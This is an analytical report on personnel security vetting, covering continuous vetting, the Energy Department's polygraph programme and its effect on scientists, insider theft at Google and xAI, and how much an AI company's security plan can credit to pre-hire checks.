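GAO auditors asked agencies and contractors about the reforms for *Federal Workforce* (2025), and agencies said they had better access to real-time information about their staff. Most agencies also said that continuous vetting had "helped to mitigate risk, save costs, increase efficiency, or provide other benefits", according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, an article reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. An agency that had only saved money could have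 agreed with that statement. Officials' opinions can help show whether a system is workable, but a count is still needed to show what it prevented.

The official statistics are also unreliable. In December 2025, GAO reported on 305 clearance statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had used for oversight. It found 39% of them inaccurate and another 24% incomplete. The problems affected all seven agencies in the sample and all eight types of data GAO examined, including continuous vetting. Officials told GAO they used the figures to assess progress only on speed. By July 2026, the office had carried out one of the 14 recommendations GAO had marked as priorities the previous year, according to *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026). Improving the data was still among the priorities.

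### What automated searches can't ask

The case of John Walker, a US Navy man who sold secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s, shows both the value of repeated checks and a weakness of automated ones. He left the Navy because he faced another five-year reinvestigation soon after his divorce and thought he could not pass it. He kept spying with the help of friends and relatives who still had access.

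Herbig and colleagues use the case to argue against relying on checks at fixed dates, because Walker could see the reinvestigation coming. PERSEREC expected unpredictable checks to deter people better. That is reasonable for someone hiding a debt or an arrest. But under the old system, Walker gave up his access because he was afraid that his ex-wife, Barbara, who knew about his spying, might tell an investigator. An automated search would not have questioned Barbara, who eventually turned him in.

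DCSA has now largely stopped offering periodic reinvestigations. Under continuous vetting, an investigator may still interview people after an alert, but if someone's records stay clean, those interviews may never happen. Even the cheaper reinvestigations that PERSEREC tested in 2003 kept interviews with ex-spouses and employers for everyone. Dropping these interviews probably means missing little ordinary misconduct, but it could do more harm in the rare case where a relative or colleague knows about espionage that no database records.

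### Would record checks have exposed the known spies?

The public record is a poor guide to how often continuous checks succeed. The investigations of Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Nicholson and Laatsch did not begin with an automated record check, but the government caught the first four before continuous vetting existed. An agency that found a spy through a bank record might also keep the method secret, and an employee who loses his clearance over debts before he has sold any secrets never becomes a known spy.

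The Ames case is the strongest argument for continuous checks. The Treasury had a record of his large cash deposit in 1985. The Defense Department began searching such records for people under investigation in 1996, and a similar search at the CIA in 1985 could have flagged Ames about four years before his colleague did. Officials would still have had to follow up the alert, and they failed to follow up the same records properly in 1990. Later spies could also learn from his mistake. By the late 1990s, PERSEREC was collecting information on how foreign intelligence services coach their agents to avoid being detected through their finances.

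Repeated checks might also have helped with Edward Snowden. A system that repeated the NSA's 2009 database search would have found the CIA's late entry about him, and travel records could have revealed his unreported trip to India. Either alert could have prompted someone to call the CIA, although neither would have proved he was going to leak. Information still doesn't pass freely between agencies. In May 2026, DCSA said that intelligence agencies' acceptance of one another's continuous vetting remained limited (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

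The pilots were unlikely to remove many spies. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the 500,000 people in the Defense Department pilot was a spy, or 50 people, and that those who lost their clearances were three times as likely as average to be spies. The 48 revocations would then have had only about a 1 in 70 chance of removing even one spy. If the department had instead removed 3% of the 500,000, as in the Army pilot, 15,000 people would have lost access, including four or five of the 50 spies. The spy rate and the threefold risk are invented, but they show why checks can find many debts and arrests without finding many spies.

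Jack Teixeira's case is a harder test because the Defense Department was already continuously vetting clearance holders in February 2022, when the FBI believes he started posting secrets. His trouble at school came before his clearance. Reading intelligence he did not need, taking notes on it and carrying documents home would not show up in police, credit, court or travel databases.

His online messages are a partial exception. In 2014, GAO said continuous evaluation could include social media checks. But the sources DVIDS listed in 2022 did not include social media, and a search of public posts would not normally reach messages in a closed chat group.

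The Army had already recognised that it would learn of some warning signs only if people reported them. Kowal's 2015 article lists behaviour that co-workers should report to supervisors or security officials, including "excessive interest in classified information outside one's need-to-know" and carelessness that continues after a manager has intervened. Teixeira's colleagues saw both, but continuous vetting could not search memoranda that never left the squadron's files. Monitoring what he opened and printed could have recorded his conduct without relying on his supervisors.

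## What do polygraphs and vetting cost in recruiting and keeping scientists?

Besides costing money, vetting can lose an employer good staff, because some honest people fail a check, some refuse to take it, and others never apply. The US Energy Department faced this problem when it began giving polygraphs to its nuclear weapons scientists, who could find work elsewhere and judge the research on the test for themselves.

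### The Energy Department's polygraph programme

The Department of Energy owns the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, gave up general polygraph screening in 1953 because false positives harmed "employee morale, personnel recruitment, lab and public relations". Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico quoted that finding at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003).

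Screening returned with the Wen Ho Lee affair. In 1998 US officials found evidence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and came to suspect Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information.

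In March 1999 the department began testing about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Examiners asked about spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. Congress and successive energy secretaries then disagreed about how many people to test.

| Date | What happened | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Screening began | about 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposed an expansion | 3,000 |
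| Autumn 1999 | Congress ordered a larger one | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said a much smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
| April 2003 | His successor, Spencer Abraham, proposed keeping the rules that had grown out of Congress's orders | potentially over 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Abraham's deputy recommended a narrower programme | about 4,500, plus random tests among another 6,000 |
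| October 2006 | The department issued its final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 in the first year |

The table shows how many people each plan covered. The department may have tested far fewer. Sources differ on the early figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Lab Polygraph Quotas Are Cut Sharply* (1999) reports that Richardson cut the number from more than 5,000 to about 1,000 under pressure from scientists and members of Congress.

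The polygraph also had one advantage for recruitment. Some new staff could get an interim clearance before their background investigation was complete if they passed a polygraph, a drug test, psychological screening and quick record checks. Starting sooner appeals to scientists who would otherwise wait months for a clearance. But this arrangement relied on passing the polygraph as evidence of loyalty, and the department ordered a review of it after the National Research Council published its findings.

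### Why the scientists objected

Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a study by a group of the laboratory's senior scientists and engineers, concluded that using polygraphs to screen employees had no adequate scientific basis. The group feared that screening would drive away talented staff, and that a false positive could damage someone's career even if investigators later cleared them. The department promised to move anyone who refused the test to an equivalent job without sensitive access, but the group doubted that such jobs existed, because work at a weapons laboratory is so specialised.

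A 1988 law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants, so scientists could usually avoid the test by leaving the laboratories for industry.

The Redmond Panel, which reviewed the laboratories' counterintelligence for a House committee in 2000, also found widespread hostility to the polygraph. It said staff attitudes ranged from rational caution to irrational emotion, and explained that scientists are most comfortable with precise, reliable techniques. The panel considered the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence. But the scientists' main complaint was about accuracy, and the National Research Council largely agreed with them two years later.

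The polygraph was only one of several grievances. In May 2000 two hard drives containing classified weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and reappeared more than a month later in an area investigators had already searched twice. The department responded to this and the Lee case with a series of new security rules, some of which also applied to laboratories that did no secret work.

That October, Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, to lead a commission on how the laboratories could protect secrets without harming their research. The Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002 that cooperation between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged". It found no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, but scientists and security staff disagreed about which information to protect and how. The commission also criticised the department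 for spending money on security without considering how much research would be lost as a result.

The commission recommended using polygraphs chiefly in investigations, and for screening only where a programme needed exceptional security. William Webster was one of its 19 members, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In the same year, Webster's own commission on the FBI recommended regular polygraphs for staff with highly classified access. The two recommendations are compatible because both would concentrate testing on people with the most sensitive access.

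In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk*, Hamre compared the department's secrets to small islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and argued that guarding the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected. Broad rules also narrow the choice of recruits. Hamre's example was a draft Defense Department regulation that would have barred non-citizens from administering unclassified computer systems labelled "sensitive", a term it did not clearly define. He thought the rule would make qualified administrators much harder to find.

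### From the National Academies' report to the 2006 rule

The National Research Council published its review, which the Energy Department had requested, in October 2002. Six months later Abraham proposed keeping the existing polygraph programme, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that this was consistent with the review because the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the review, told the Senate hearing that after two years' work his committee had not reacted positively to hearing that nothing would change.

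Abraham then asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to reconsider. McSlarrow accepted many of the criticisms but still thought the test was useful for a smaller group. In *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (2003), he compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, but agencies still investigate it, without treating it as proof.

The comparison is reasonable for deciding what to do about one failed test. It works less well as a defence of mass screening, because tips usually concern only a few people, while a polygraph programme tests everyone and can produce hundreds of false leads at once. Investigators have to follow up each one, and the scientists concerned remain under suspicion in the meantime.

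McSlarrow proposed that nobody should lose access over a polygraph result if an investigation found nothing else against them. He also wanted a review board that consulted the director of the employee's laboratory, partly because officials sometimes left such cases undecided. Bingaman replied that these protections would not solve the morale problem, and McSlarrow agreed. Bingaman also argued that, since the National Research Council had found screening unreliable, the logical response was to stop it rather than do less of it.

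The final rule, in October 2006, went further than McSlarrow had recommended. It ended routine screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. The department would now require a test only in these circumstances:

- A counterintelligence evaluation suggested that the person might have secret or unreported foreign ties.
- The person's work involved another agency that required a polygraph.
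- Another agency asked the department to test someone it was about to receive on assignment.
- The department selected the person for a random counterintelligence evaluation.
- The department was investigating a specific incident.

The Energy Department rejected calls to abolish polygraphs, according to FAS's *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. Random testing was a compromise between security and staffing. The National Research Council thought unpredictable tests probably deter people better than tests at fixed intervals, and a random programme can provide this deterrence while testing only a small share of staff each year.

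### How many scientists left or stayed away?

The most detailed figures come from a survey of Sandia employees that Robert Easterling described in September 1999, in comments on the department's proposed rule. *Polygraphs and Security* quotes these results for staff reactions to a polygraph requirement:

| Reaction | Would | Might |
|---|---|---|
| Move out of a job that required a polygraph | 9% | 23% |
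| Resign from Sandia | 2% | 13% |

An estimated 27% of technical staff would not have applied to Sandia if it had required a polygraph. About half of those surveyed expected polygraphs to have a somewhat negative effect on morale, another third expected a very negative effect, and 3% expected a positive one.

These stated intentions probably exaggerate what people would do. Respondents could say they would resign without having to give up a salary, colleagues and perhaps a home. The department was still deciding on its rule, so opponents of the test had a reason to sound determined. The 27% figure also relies on people guessing what they would have done years earlier, when they may have known little about polygraphs and badly wanted the job.

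Even so, far more people said they would have stayed away than said they would leave. This is plausible because an applicant gives up much less by choosing another employer than an established scientist does by resigning. An employer who tracks only resignations could therefore miss most of the people it loses to screening.

Other evidence is mostly second-hand. Senator Pete Domenici said many employees had told him they were unsure whether to continue in national security work if they had to take a polygraph. Fox News' *Energy Department Ends Polygraph Tests for High Security Workers* reports critics' claims that polygraphs had kept good scientists away and caused others to quit. UPI (2002) quotes unnamed scientists at two laboratories who said new security procedures had hampered recruitment, particularly from overseas. Their remarks were about security changes in general, so we can't tell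 from them how much harm the polygraph did.

According to Hamre's article, foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000, which doesn't suggest a sudden loss of foreign researchers. But the department introduced polygraphs for work that these laboratories did not do, and the figures stop soon after the crackdown began.

McSlarrow's testimony is the nearest thing to a count of departures. He knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had chosen other work within the nuclear weapons complex to avoid a polygraph. He assumed others had turned down jobs, but did not think the workforce had become unable to do its work. His account is much less alarming than the survey. A laboratory of 2,000 people would lose 40 if 2% of its staff resigned.

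McSlarrow's evidence is also weak. He was defending a programme he wanted to keep in some form, and senior officials don't hear from scientists who never apply. Fienberg told the same hearing that the department had suspended its 2000 policy until his committee reported. If so, most of the staff it formally covered may never have taken a polygraph, and the small number of known departures is weak evidence of what full screening would have done.

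The Congressional Research Service's history of the programme gives no count of resignations, transfers or refused job offers, though the department could have collected one fairly easily. It changed the list of jobs that required a polygraph several times between 1999 and 2006, so it could have compared resignations and rejected offers in those jobs with those in similar jobs that required no test. If departures rose only where testing began, the polygraph would be the likely cause. Comparing the same jobs before and after 1999 would be less useful, because the Lee case, the missing hard drives and the other new rules could also have affected morale.

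A count would still not measure the loss of quality. Suppose 27% of potential applicants refuse to take a polygraph. A laboratory with 200 good candidates for ten jobs can still fill them with good people. But if only three people in the country have the right expertise for a job, and each has a 27% chance of refusing, there is a 61% chance that at least one will refuse. The laboratory might still fill the post, but with someone much less suitable.

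### A laboratory of 2,000 people

A laboratory may lose some working time even from scientists who accept the test, if they fail it. If the National Research Council's example applied to a laboratory of 2,000 people, 2 of them spies, about 320 innocent people would fail at the strict setting, and the test would flag an average of 1.6 spies.

Suppose everyone who fails loses access to sensitive work for three months while investigators check their finances, travel and contacts. The three-month figure is invented to illustrate how the lost time adds up.

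| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail | Years of sensitive work lost by innocent staff | Years lost per spy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.6 | 0.4 | about 320 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Lenient | 0.4 | 1.6 | about 8 | about 2 | about 5 |

If 5% of the innocent people who failed at the strict setting resigned, the laboratory would lose 16 scientists, or 10 for every spy flagged.

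Repeated testing makes an innocent person more likely to fail at least once. McSlarrow's plan would have tested people in the most sensitive jobs before they received access and at least every five years after that. Someone who stayed for fifteen years would take at least four tests. If an innocent person had a 16% chance of failing each time, and the results were independent, about half of all innocent staff would fail at least once. In practice, some people probably react strongly every time, so fewer people would fail, but they would come under suspicion repeatedly.

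The department's real failure rate was much lower than in the strict example. McSlarrow told the Senate committee that it was far below 16%, though he would give the number only in a closed session. According to the Sandia study, the department had expected in 1999 that about 2% of tests would indicate deception, or 40 people in a laboratory of 2,000. In the Defense Department's programme, about 3% of tests turned up something.

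But the National Research Council warned that a programme that fails so few people must miss most liars. Supporters therefore can't credit the same programme with a strict setting's success at flagging spies and a lenient setting's small effect on staff.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. In a written statement in the hearing record, Representative Ellen Tauscher cited the council's work to claim both that more than 99% of employees who fail are telling the truth and that a spy is far more likely to pass than fail. In the council's example, the first claim is true only at the strict setting and the second only at the lenient one. Both could be true at the same setting if spies were much rarer than 1 in 1,000, which they may well be.

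### Does the test put off the right people?

Defenders of polygraphs can argue that some of the people who stay away are those the test is meant to deter, and the National Research Council accepted that this may be true. Frank Horvath, a criminal justice professor, defended screening in CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* by asking what other technique could catch an applicant who intended to spy.

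This reply is partly right, but discouraging spies from applying makes the workforce safer per person employed only if the test puts off a larger share of spies than of honest people. The table starts with 1,000 potential applicants, one of whom is a spy. All the percentages are invented.

| Honest people put off | Chance that the spy is put off | Honest people lost | Average share of spies among those who still apply |
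|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | about 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 50% | about 100 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 10% | None | about 100 | about 1 in 900 |

In the third row, the test nearly halves the risk from each person hired, but the employer loses about 200 honest applicants for every spy the test deters. An employer with plenty of good applicants might accept that. The last row is the worst outcome, because honest people leave the pool while the spy stays. This could happen if a foreign intelligence service had coached the spy and told him he would probably pass.

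McSlarrow said that polygraphs at other federal agencies had detected applicants whom foreign governments had told to apply. He gave no numbers in public. If he is right, these cases are evidence that the test can help to detect spies, but not that it deters them, because these applicants applied anyway.

The Sandia survey also suggests that many of the people who object to the polygraph are not the people it is meant to catch. The respondents worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where many jobs require a clearance, so a large share of them had probably passed a background investigation. Their colleagues objected in print that the test was unscientific, and the country's leading scientific advisers later reached much the same view. Some people with something to hide may have used that argument as an excuse, but they are unlikely to have made up most of the 27%.

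Bingaman told McSlarrow that he assumed the polygraph deterred as many people from working at the laboratories as it did spies. He presumably meant that losing honest applicants mattered at least as much as keeping out spies, since losing only one honest scientist for each spy kept out would be a strong argument for the test. If 1 in 1,000 applicants is a spy, even a test that deters every spy and only 1% of honest people turns away about ten honest applicants for each spy.

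## How far does evidence from government carry over to AI companies?

AI companies have even more trouble than the nuclear laboratories keeping staff who can find work elsewhere. They also have far fewer known cases of insider theft to learn from. The best documented is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of similar theft.

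### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps computer chips train AI models. Starting in May 2022, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He had uploaded more than 14,000 pages by December 2023, according to The Wire China's report on his trial.

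The stolen secrets described Google's AI chips, a networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's list does not include model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence of that was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

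The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers said the files were personal notes on his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone.

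The table shows when other people could have noticed what he was doing. It is based on The Wire China's account and the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024).

| When | What Ding did | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China | Almost nobody else |
| May 2022 | Began uploading files | Google, from its logs |
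| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China for nearly five months and met investors for a start-up | Border authorities, and Google if he logged in from there |
| November 2023 | Presented his own company at an investor event in Beijing | The audience, and readers of the organiser's published summary |
| December 2023 | Uploaded 66 more files | Google, which questioned him |

On the public evidence, a background investigation in 2019 would have found no sign that Ding planned to steal anything. He had a master's degree from the University of Southern California, had worked for two established chip-design firms and had recently bought a townhouse. His first known contact with the recruiter came fifteen months after he joined Google.

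The government's rules would still have kept Ding out, because US clearances normally go only to citizens and he was a Chinese national. That nationality rule needs no investigation, and it also excludes every other foreign engineer.

Repeat checks might have done slightly better, though a five-year reinvestigation would not have been due until spring 2024, a few months after he resigned. Continuous checks of travel records could have revealed his long stay in China, but many honest employees visit relatives abroad, so the trip would have justified little more than asking him about it. A search for his name after the Beijing event could have found the organiser's summary, which described him as the founder of a company.

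### How Google noticed

Google's security staff noticed the 66 uploads in early December 2023. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

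About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google then searched Ding's earlier activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

Like Aldrich Ames's polygraphs, the first inquiry was weak because it relied on the suspect's own explanation. Google already had logs that could have contradicted that explanation. It had reason to search them at the time, since an employee who has just copied dozens of files to a private account may well have done it before.

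Google's failure to notice the original uploads is easier to excuse. A Google security employee testified that Ding's method of copying removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that the monitoring software relied on to recognise sensitive files. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded about six million events a day. Flagging just 1 in 100,000 of them would have given staff about 60 alerts to examine a day.

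Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That is harsh on the staff who missed the uploads, but a fairer description of how Google handled the badge. The indictment describes a system meant to raise an alert when someone's badge and laptop appear in different places, yet Google did not act on the mismatch. The intern who scanned the badge testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance. This habit made a warning sign look ordinary, as a common habit also did in Jack Teixeira's unit.

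### Xuechen Li at xAI

The public evidence about Li comes mainly from allegations by xAI, his former employer. He had a Stanford doctorate, joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). xAI alleges that in July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later. The company says he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and later admitted it in writing.

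xAI also sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", which prevents xAI from bringing the same claims again, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reported. It did not decide the claims against Li himself.

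Even if all of xAI's allegations are true, nothing in them suggests that an investigation in early 2024 would have found a problem. The alleged motive, a job at a rival, arose more than a year later. Searching for debts would not have helped either. Li had just received about $7 million from selling xAI shares, and the company alleges that he copied the files on the day the last of the money became available.

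Two cases are too few to show how often vetting would help, and companies may deal with other thefts privately, without going to court. In both cases, however, the useful evidence appeared after hiring, mostly on the company's own computers.

### Where vetting could help a company more

An AI company can investigate a small group thoroughly. If 200 of its employees could copy its most valuable weights, a check with a 1% false positive rate would flag about two innocent people, compared with about 1,000 in a cleared population of 100,000. The company could interview those two people without disrupting its research.

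The base rate may also be higher in such a group. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights has only 200 people to approach. If it recruited one, the base rate would be 0.5%, about the same as among the 198 CIA employees who knew about the operations that Ames betrayed. That possibility is a reason to look carefully at a small group, but 0.5% isn't an estimate of the risk, because nobody knows whether any AI company has such an insider.

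Stealing weights could also take much less time than most espionage. Robert Hanssen spied intermittently for more than twenty years, and Ding uploaded files for about a year, so their employers had many chances to catch them. An insider who wants one set of weights might need only one opportunity to copy it. Reinvestigations and record checks would then come too late, so vetting would have to work before the company grants access.

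The same fact makes technical limits more attractive. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a company can restrict or slow large transfers out of the systems that hold them. Edward Snowden's job involved moving files in bulk, but few AI researchers should need to move a full set of weights outside the company. Ding's PDF files were much harder to distinguish from normal work than a transfer of weights would be.

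### Where it could help less

People often leave AI companies for rivals, which makes the usual warning signs less informative. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 engineers leave in a year, and two of them take files but nobody else does. The rate of theft is 0.2% among all engineers and 1% among those who leave. That is a good reason to review every departing engineer's recent transfers, but 198 of the 200 people reviewed will have done nothing wrong.

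Much of what a rival wants is also in employees' heads. In August 2022 the head of the Chinese start-up that was hiring Ding asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". The distinction is real, though he was wrong to think it excused everything he did. Engineers may generally take their skills and experience to a new employer, and California courts won't enforce most agreements that forbid them to join a competitor, so vetting can't prevent this kind of loss.

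The penalties for stealing a company's secrets are also weaker, so they are less likely to deter someone who weighs the likely punishment. Classification laws do not cover most of what AI companies want to protect, so prosecutors usually have to rely on trade-secret law and prove that the information was secret and that its secrecy made it valuable. Ding was sentenced to just under a year, which was above the standard range of zero to six months. Teixeira received 15 years for leaking classified documents, though his crime was different.

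In the AI industry, opinions are an especially poor guide to who will spy or leak, because researchers often argue in public about the dangers of their work and criticise their employers. Such criticism is as weak a warning sign as Ana Montes's politics were. An AI company that treated it as disloyalty would flag a large part of its research staff and teach the rest to keep quiet, so it would lose the chance to hear about grievances early.

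Some disclosures that a company dislikes are lawful. A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Since January 2026, California has also protected certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither law protects someone who sells model weights or posts them online. But a vetting programme that tried to predict all "leaking" would count keeping out some legitimate whistleblowers as a success.

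### What a US company may lawfully check

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that job applicants take a polygraph. It also covers similar devices, such as those said to detect lies from a person's voice. The act does not apply to government employers, and it lets federal agencies test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. Employees of an AI company with defence contracts might take a government polygraph, but the exemption does not allow the company to run its own.

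Some security firms and drug manufacturers may give polygraph tests to certain applicants. The exemption most relevant to an AI company covers investigations of a specific loss, including theft and industrial espionage. The company may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the missing property and the company has reasonable suspicion that they were involved. A company whose model weights were stolen therefore could not test 200 employees just because they could have copied them. The company must explain its grounds in writing, the employee may refuse, and the company can't dismiss anyone on the result alone. California law separately forbids employers to make a polygraph a condition of employment.

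The act still allows the specific-incident test, which has better scientific support than screening, so AI companies lose less from the ban than it might seem. They do lose the chance to obtain the admissions that agencies get during polygraph screening, although they can still conduct long, careful interviews.

A company may hire an outside firm to investigate an applicant, but the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission first. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the company must give the applicant a copy, so that mistakes can be caught. Applicants for government jobs also sign releases, but government investigators can then get much more information.

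| Subject | Government investigator | Private employer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Police, court and FBI records, including arrests | Convictions, normally only after a conditional job offer; background-check firms generally can't report those over seven years old |
| Credit | Credit reports | Credit reports for certain jobs, including many with access to trade secrets |
| Large cash deposits | Treasury records | No access to those records |
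| Foreign travel | Border records | What the employee reports or the company's own systems show |
| Friends and neighbours | Interviews | Interviews, with notice and consent |
| Foreign intelligence contacts | Intelligence agencies' files | Only what an agency chooses to share |

The powers that companies lack are mostly ones that matter for espionage. A company could have bought a credit report on Ames, but could not have obtained the Treasury and bank records that exposed him. Lying on the government's questionnaire, as Glenn Shriver did, is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

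References can be unreliable when the checker uses contact details supplied by the applicant. When Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee. Prosecutors said he had created the referee's email address himself and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a planned call. A company can avoid this by finding the referee's number itself, which requires no special legal powers.

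California also limits what a company may ask and what it may do with the answers. Most employers there can't ask applicants about past cannabis use, although drug use is a common reason for losing a government clearance. They also may not try to control employees' political activities. Federal law forbids them to reject people because of their national origin, so a company can't act on the government's concern with foreign ties by turning away applicants born in China. The Supreme Court's ruling in Egan's case shields an agency's security judgment from outside review, but a private employer may have to defend its decision in court.

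Companies own the laptops and networks where theft is likely to happen, which gives them an advantage over government investigators, who mostly study an applicant's life outside work. Companies can also usually restrict a worker's access immediately, without waiting months for a formal revocation.

### What the developers say they do

The indictment of Ding gives an unusually detailed account of Google's protections. It lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, records of file transfers, limits on access from certain countries and extra restrictions on sensitive files. Google also trained its staff and made them sign confidentiality agreements. The list does not mention background checks on applicants. Google may well have made such checks, since prosecutors listed only examples of its protections. But the list shows which measures prosecutors thought would persuade a court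 that Google had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on managing dangerous capabilities. The version in force from May 2025 set a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could give serious help to people making chemical or biological weapons. The standard covered theft by many kinds of outsiders and some employees, but it excluded insiders with lasting access to the systems that process model weights and insiders who could request more access to those systems.

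That exclusion covered the people in the best position to steal the weights. Anthropic may still have taken precautions against them, but it did not claim that those precautions, including any vetting, would be enough to stop them.

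## How much risk reduction should an AI company's security plan credit to vetting?

A security plan divides a limited budget among many controls, so it should be based on at least a rough estimate of how much harm each one prevents. The plan can reasonably credit pre-hire investigations with preventing about 10% of the expected harm from insiders, but the evidence is so thin that the true figure could be close to zero or as high as a third. Expected harm is the chance of each kind of incident multiplied by the damage it would do, so a small chance of losing model weights may outweigh frequent minor leaks.

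### Estimating the credit for checks before hiring

An investigation before hiring prevents harm only if the future insider already shows some sign that an investigator could discover, the investigator finds it, and the company then refuses the person or keeps them away from sensitive systems. The credit is therefore

credit = share of expected harm from people with a discoverable sign × chance that investigators find it × chance that the company acts on it

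| Case | Harm from people with a discoverable sign | Chance of finding it | Chance of acting on it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 60% | about 11% |
| High | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

These cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of the inputs for an AI company. Even in the high case, about two-thirds of the harm remains.

Any estimate of the share of harm that comes from people with a warning sign that vetting could find is mostly a guess. Ana Montes was working for Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her, but Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Linwei Ding apparently turned years after they were hired. We can't calculate the share from a few famous cases, which also leave out everyone who was never caught.

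Little evidence shows how likely investigators are to find a sign. Carney's figures exclude files in which everything stayed hidden, so they can't show how often investigators uncover a secret that a spy is determined to keep. A company would probably find less than a government, because it can't search Treasury, border or intelligence records.

The best evidence is about the chance that an employer acts on what vetting finds, and it is discouraging. Adjudicators in Crawford and Riedel's pilot refused or revoked a clearance in only about 5% of cases with major negative information. Using 5% instead of 60% in the middle case would reduce the credit to 0.9%, which is too low because most negative information concerns ordinary problems, and an adjudicator would rarely overlook secret dealings with a foreign intelligence service. But if the only sign is a debt or an old conviction, a company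 will usually hire the person anyway, and usually should. It could still act on the sign by giving the person work that doesn't involve the weights, which hurts the company much less than losing a good engineer.

### Which insiders could vetting stop?

The right credit depends on what kind of insider a company expects to do the most harm.

| Kind of insider | What checks before hiring might find | Vetting tools that could help | Main limitation |
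|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrator, who already works for a foreign state or a rival | False history, hidden contacts or payments | Checks of identity, jobs and degrees; referees whom the company finds itself; government intelligence files | The career may be genuine, and companies can't search the files |
| Later recruit | Perhaps debts, often nothing | Repeated record checks, reports from colleagues | The approach may leave no record |
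| Coerced employee | A secret that someone could expose | An interview that brings out the secret; a safe way to report threats | Threats can work on loyal people with nothing to hide |
| Ideological leaker | Opinions that many loyal colleagues share | Follow-up of specific broken rules | Opinions are poor evidence, and the motive may arise later |
| Departing thief | Perhaps a similar theft from an earlier employer | References from earlier employers | The motive often arises with a new job offer |

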